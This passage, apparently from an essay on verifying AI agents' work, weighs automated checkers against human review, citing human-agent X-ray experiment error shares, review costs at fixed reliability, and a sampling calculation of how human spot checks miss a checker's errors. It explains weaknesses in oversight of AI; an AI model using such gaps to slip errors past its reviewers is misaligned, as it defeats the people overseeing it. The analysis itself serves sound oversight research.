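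Cho is sceptical about leaving the checking entirely to algorithms, because the automatic registration check failed in over 6% of cases and relied on restrictive assumptions that did not carry over to other uses. But that check dates from 2015, so its results don't show what a current model could do. Its failure rate also means little without a comparison, since people judging alignments by eye have often done much worse.

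Mixed teams provide better evidence for keeping people involved. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) recorded who corrected whom in three experiments run by a person and several AI agents. Errors that the person caught in others' work made up 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections, and those that the lead agent caught made up 18%, 25% and 22%. The agents often found problems through code and logs, while the person could check whether the results made physical and scientific sense. The person also made mistakes, once stating that no data had been collected when the files showed otherwise. The percentages cover only errors that somebody caught, so they can't show how many the whole team missed.

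Accuracy alone does not show how much human work a system will save. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 jobs. The same paper cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which still relied mainly on human evaluation.

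Some judgements will be hard to hand over. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect user review to remain important even as models improve, because people's idea of a correct result is partly personal and changes as the work proceeds. A checker can't enforce the exemption for regular customers if the manager hasn't told anyone about it.

Someone then has to verify the checker's work. Bengio and colleagues report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and that people may struggle to understand and verify the resulting system of oversight. A person can review a sample of the checker's decisions, but a small sample can easily miss its errors. Suppose an agent does 1,000 jobs and gets 50 wrong, and a checker stops 40 of those 50 with no false alarms. Ten bad jobs remain among the 960 it passes. A person who reviews 50 of the 960 at random has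 about a 42% chance of drawing at least one of the ten. Reviewing 200 raises the chance to about 90%, but the person must still recognize the error. Planting known errors among the jobs would test the checker with far fewer reviews, but only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.
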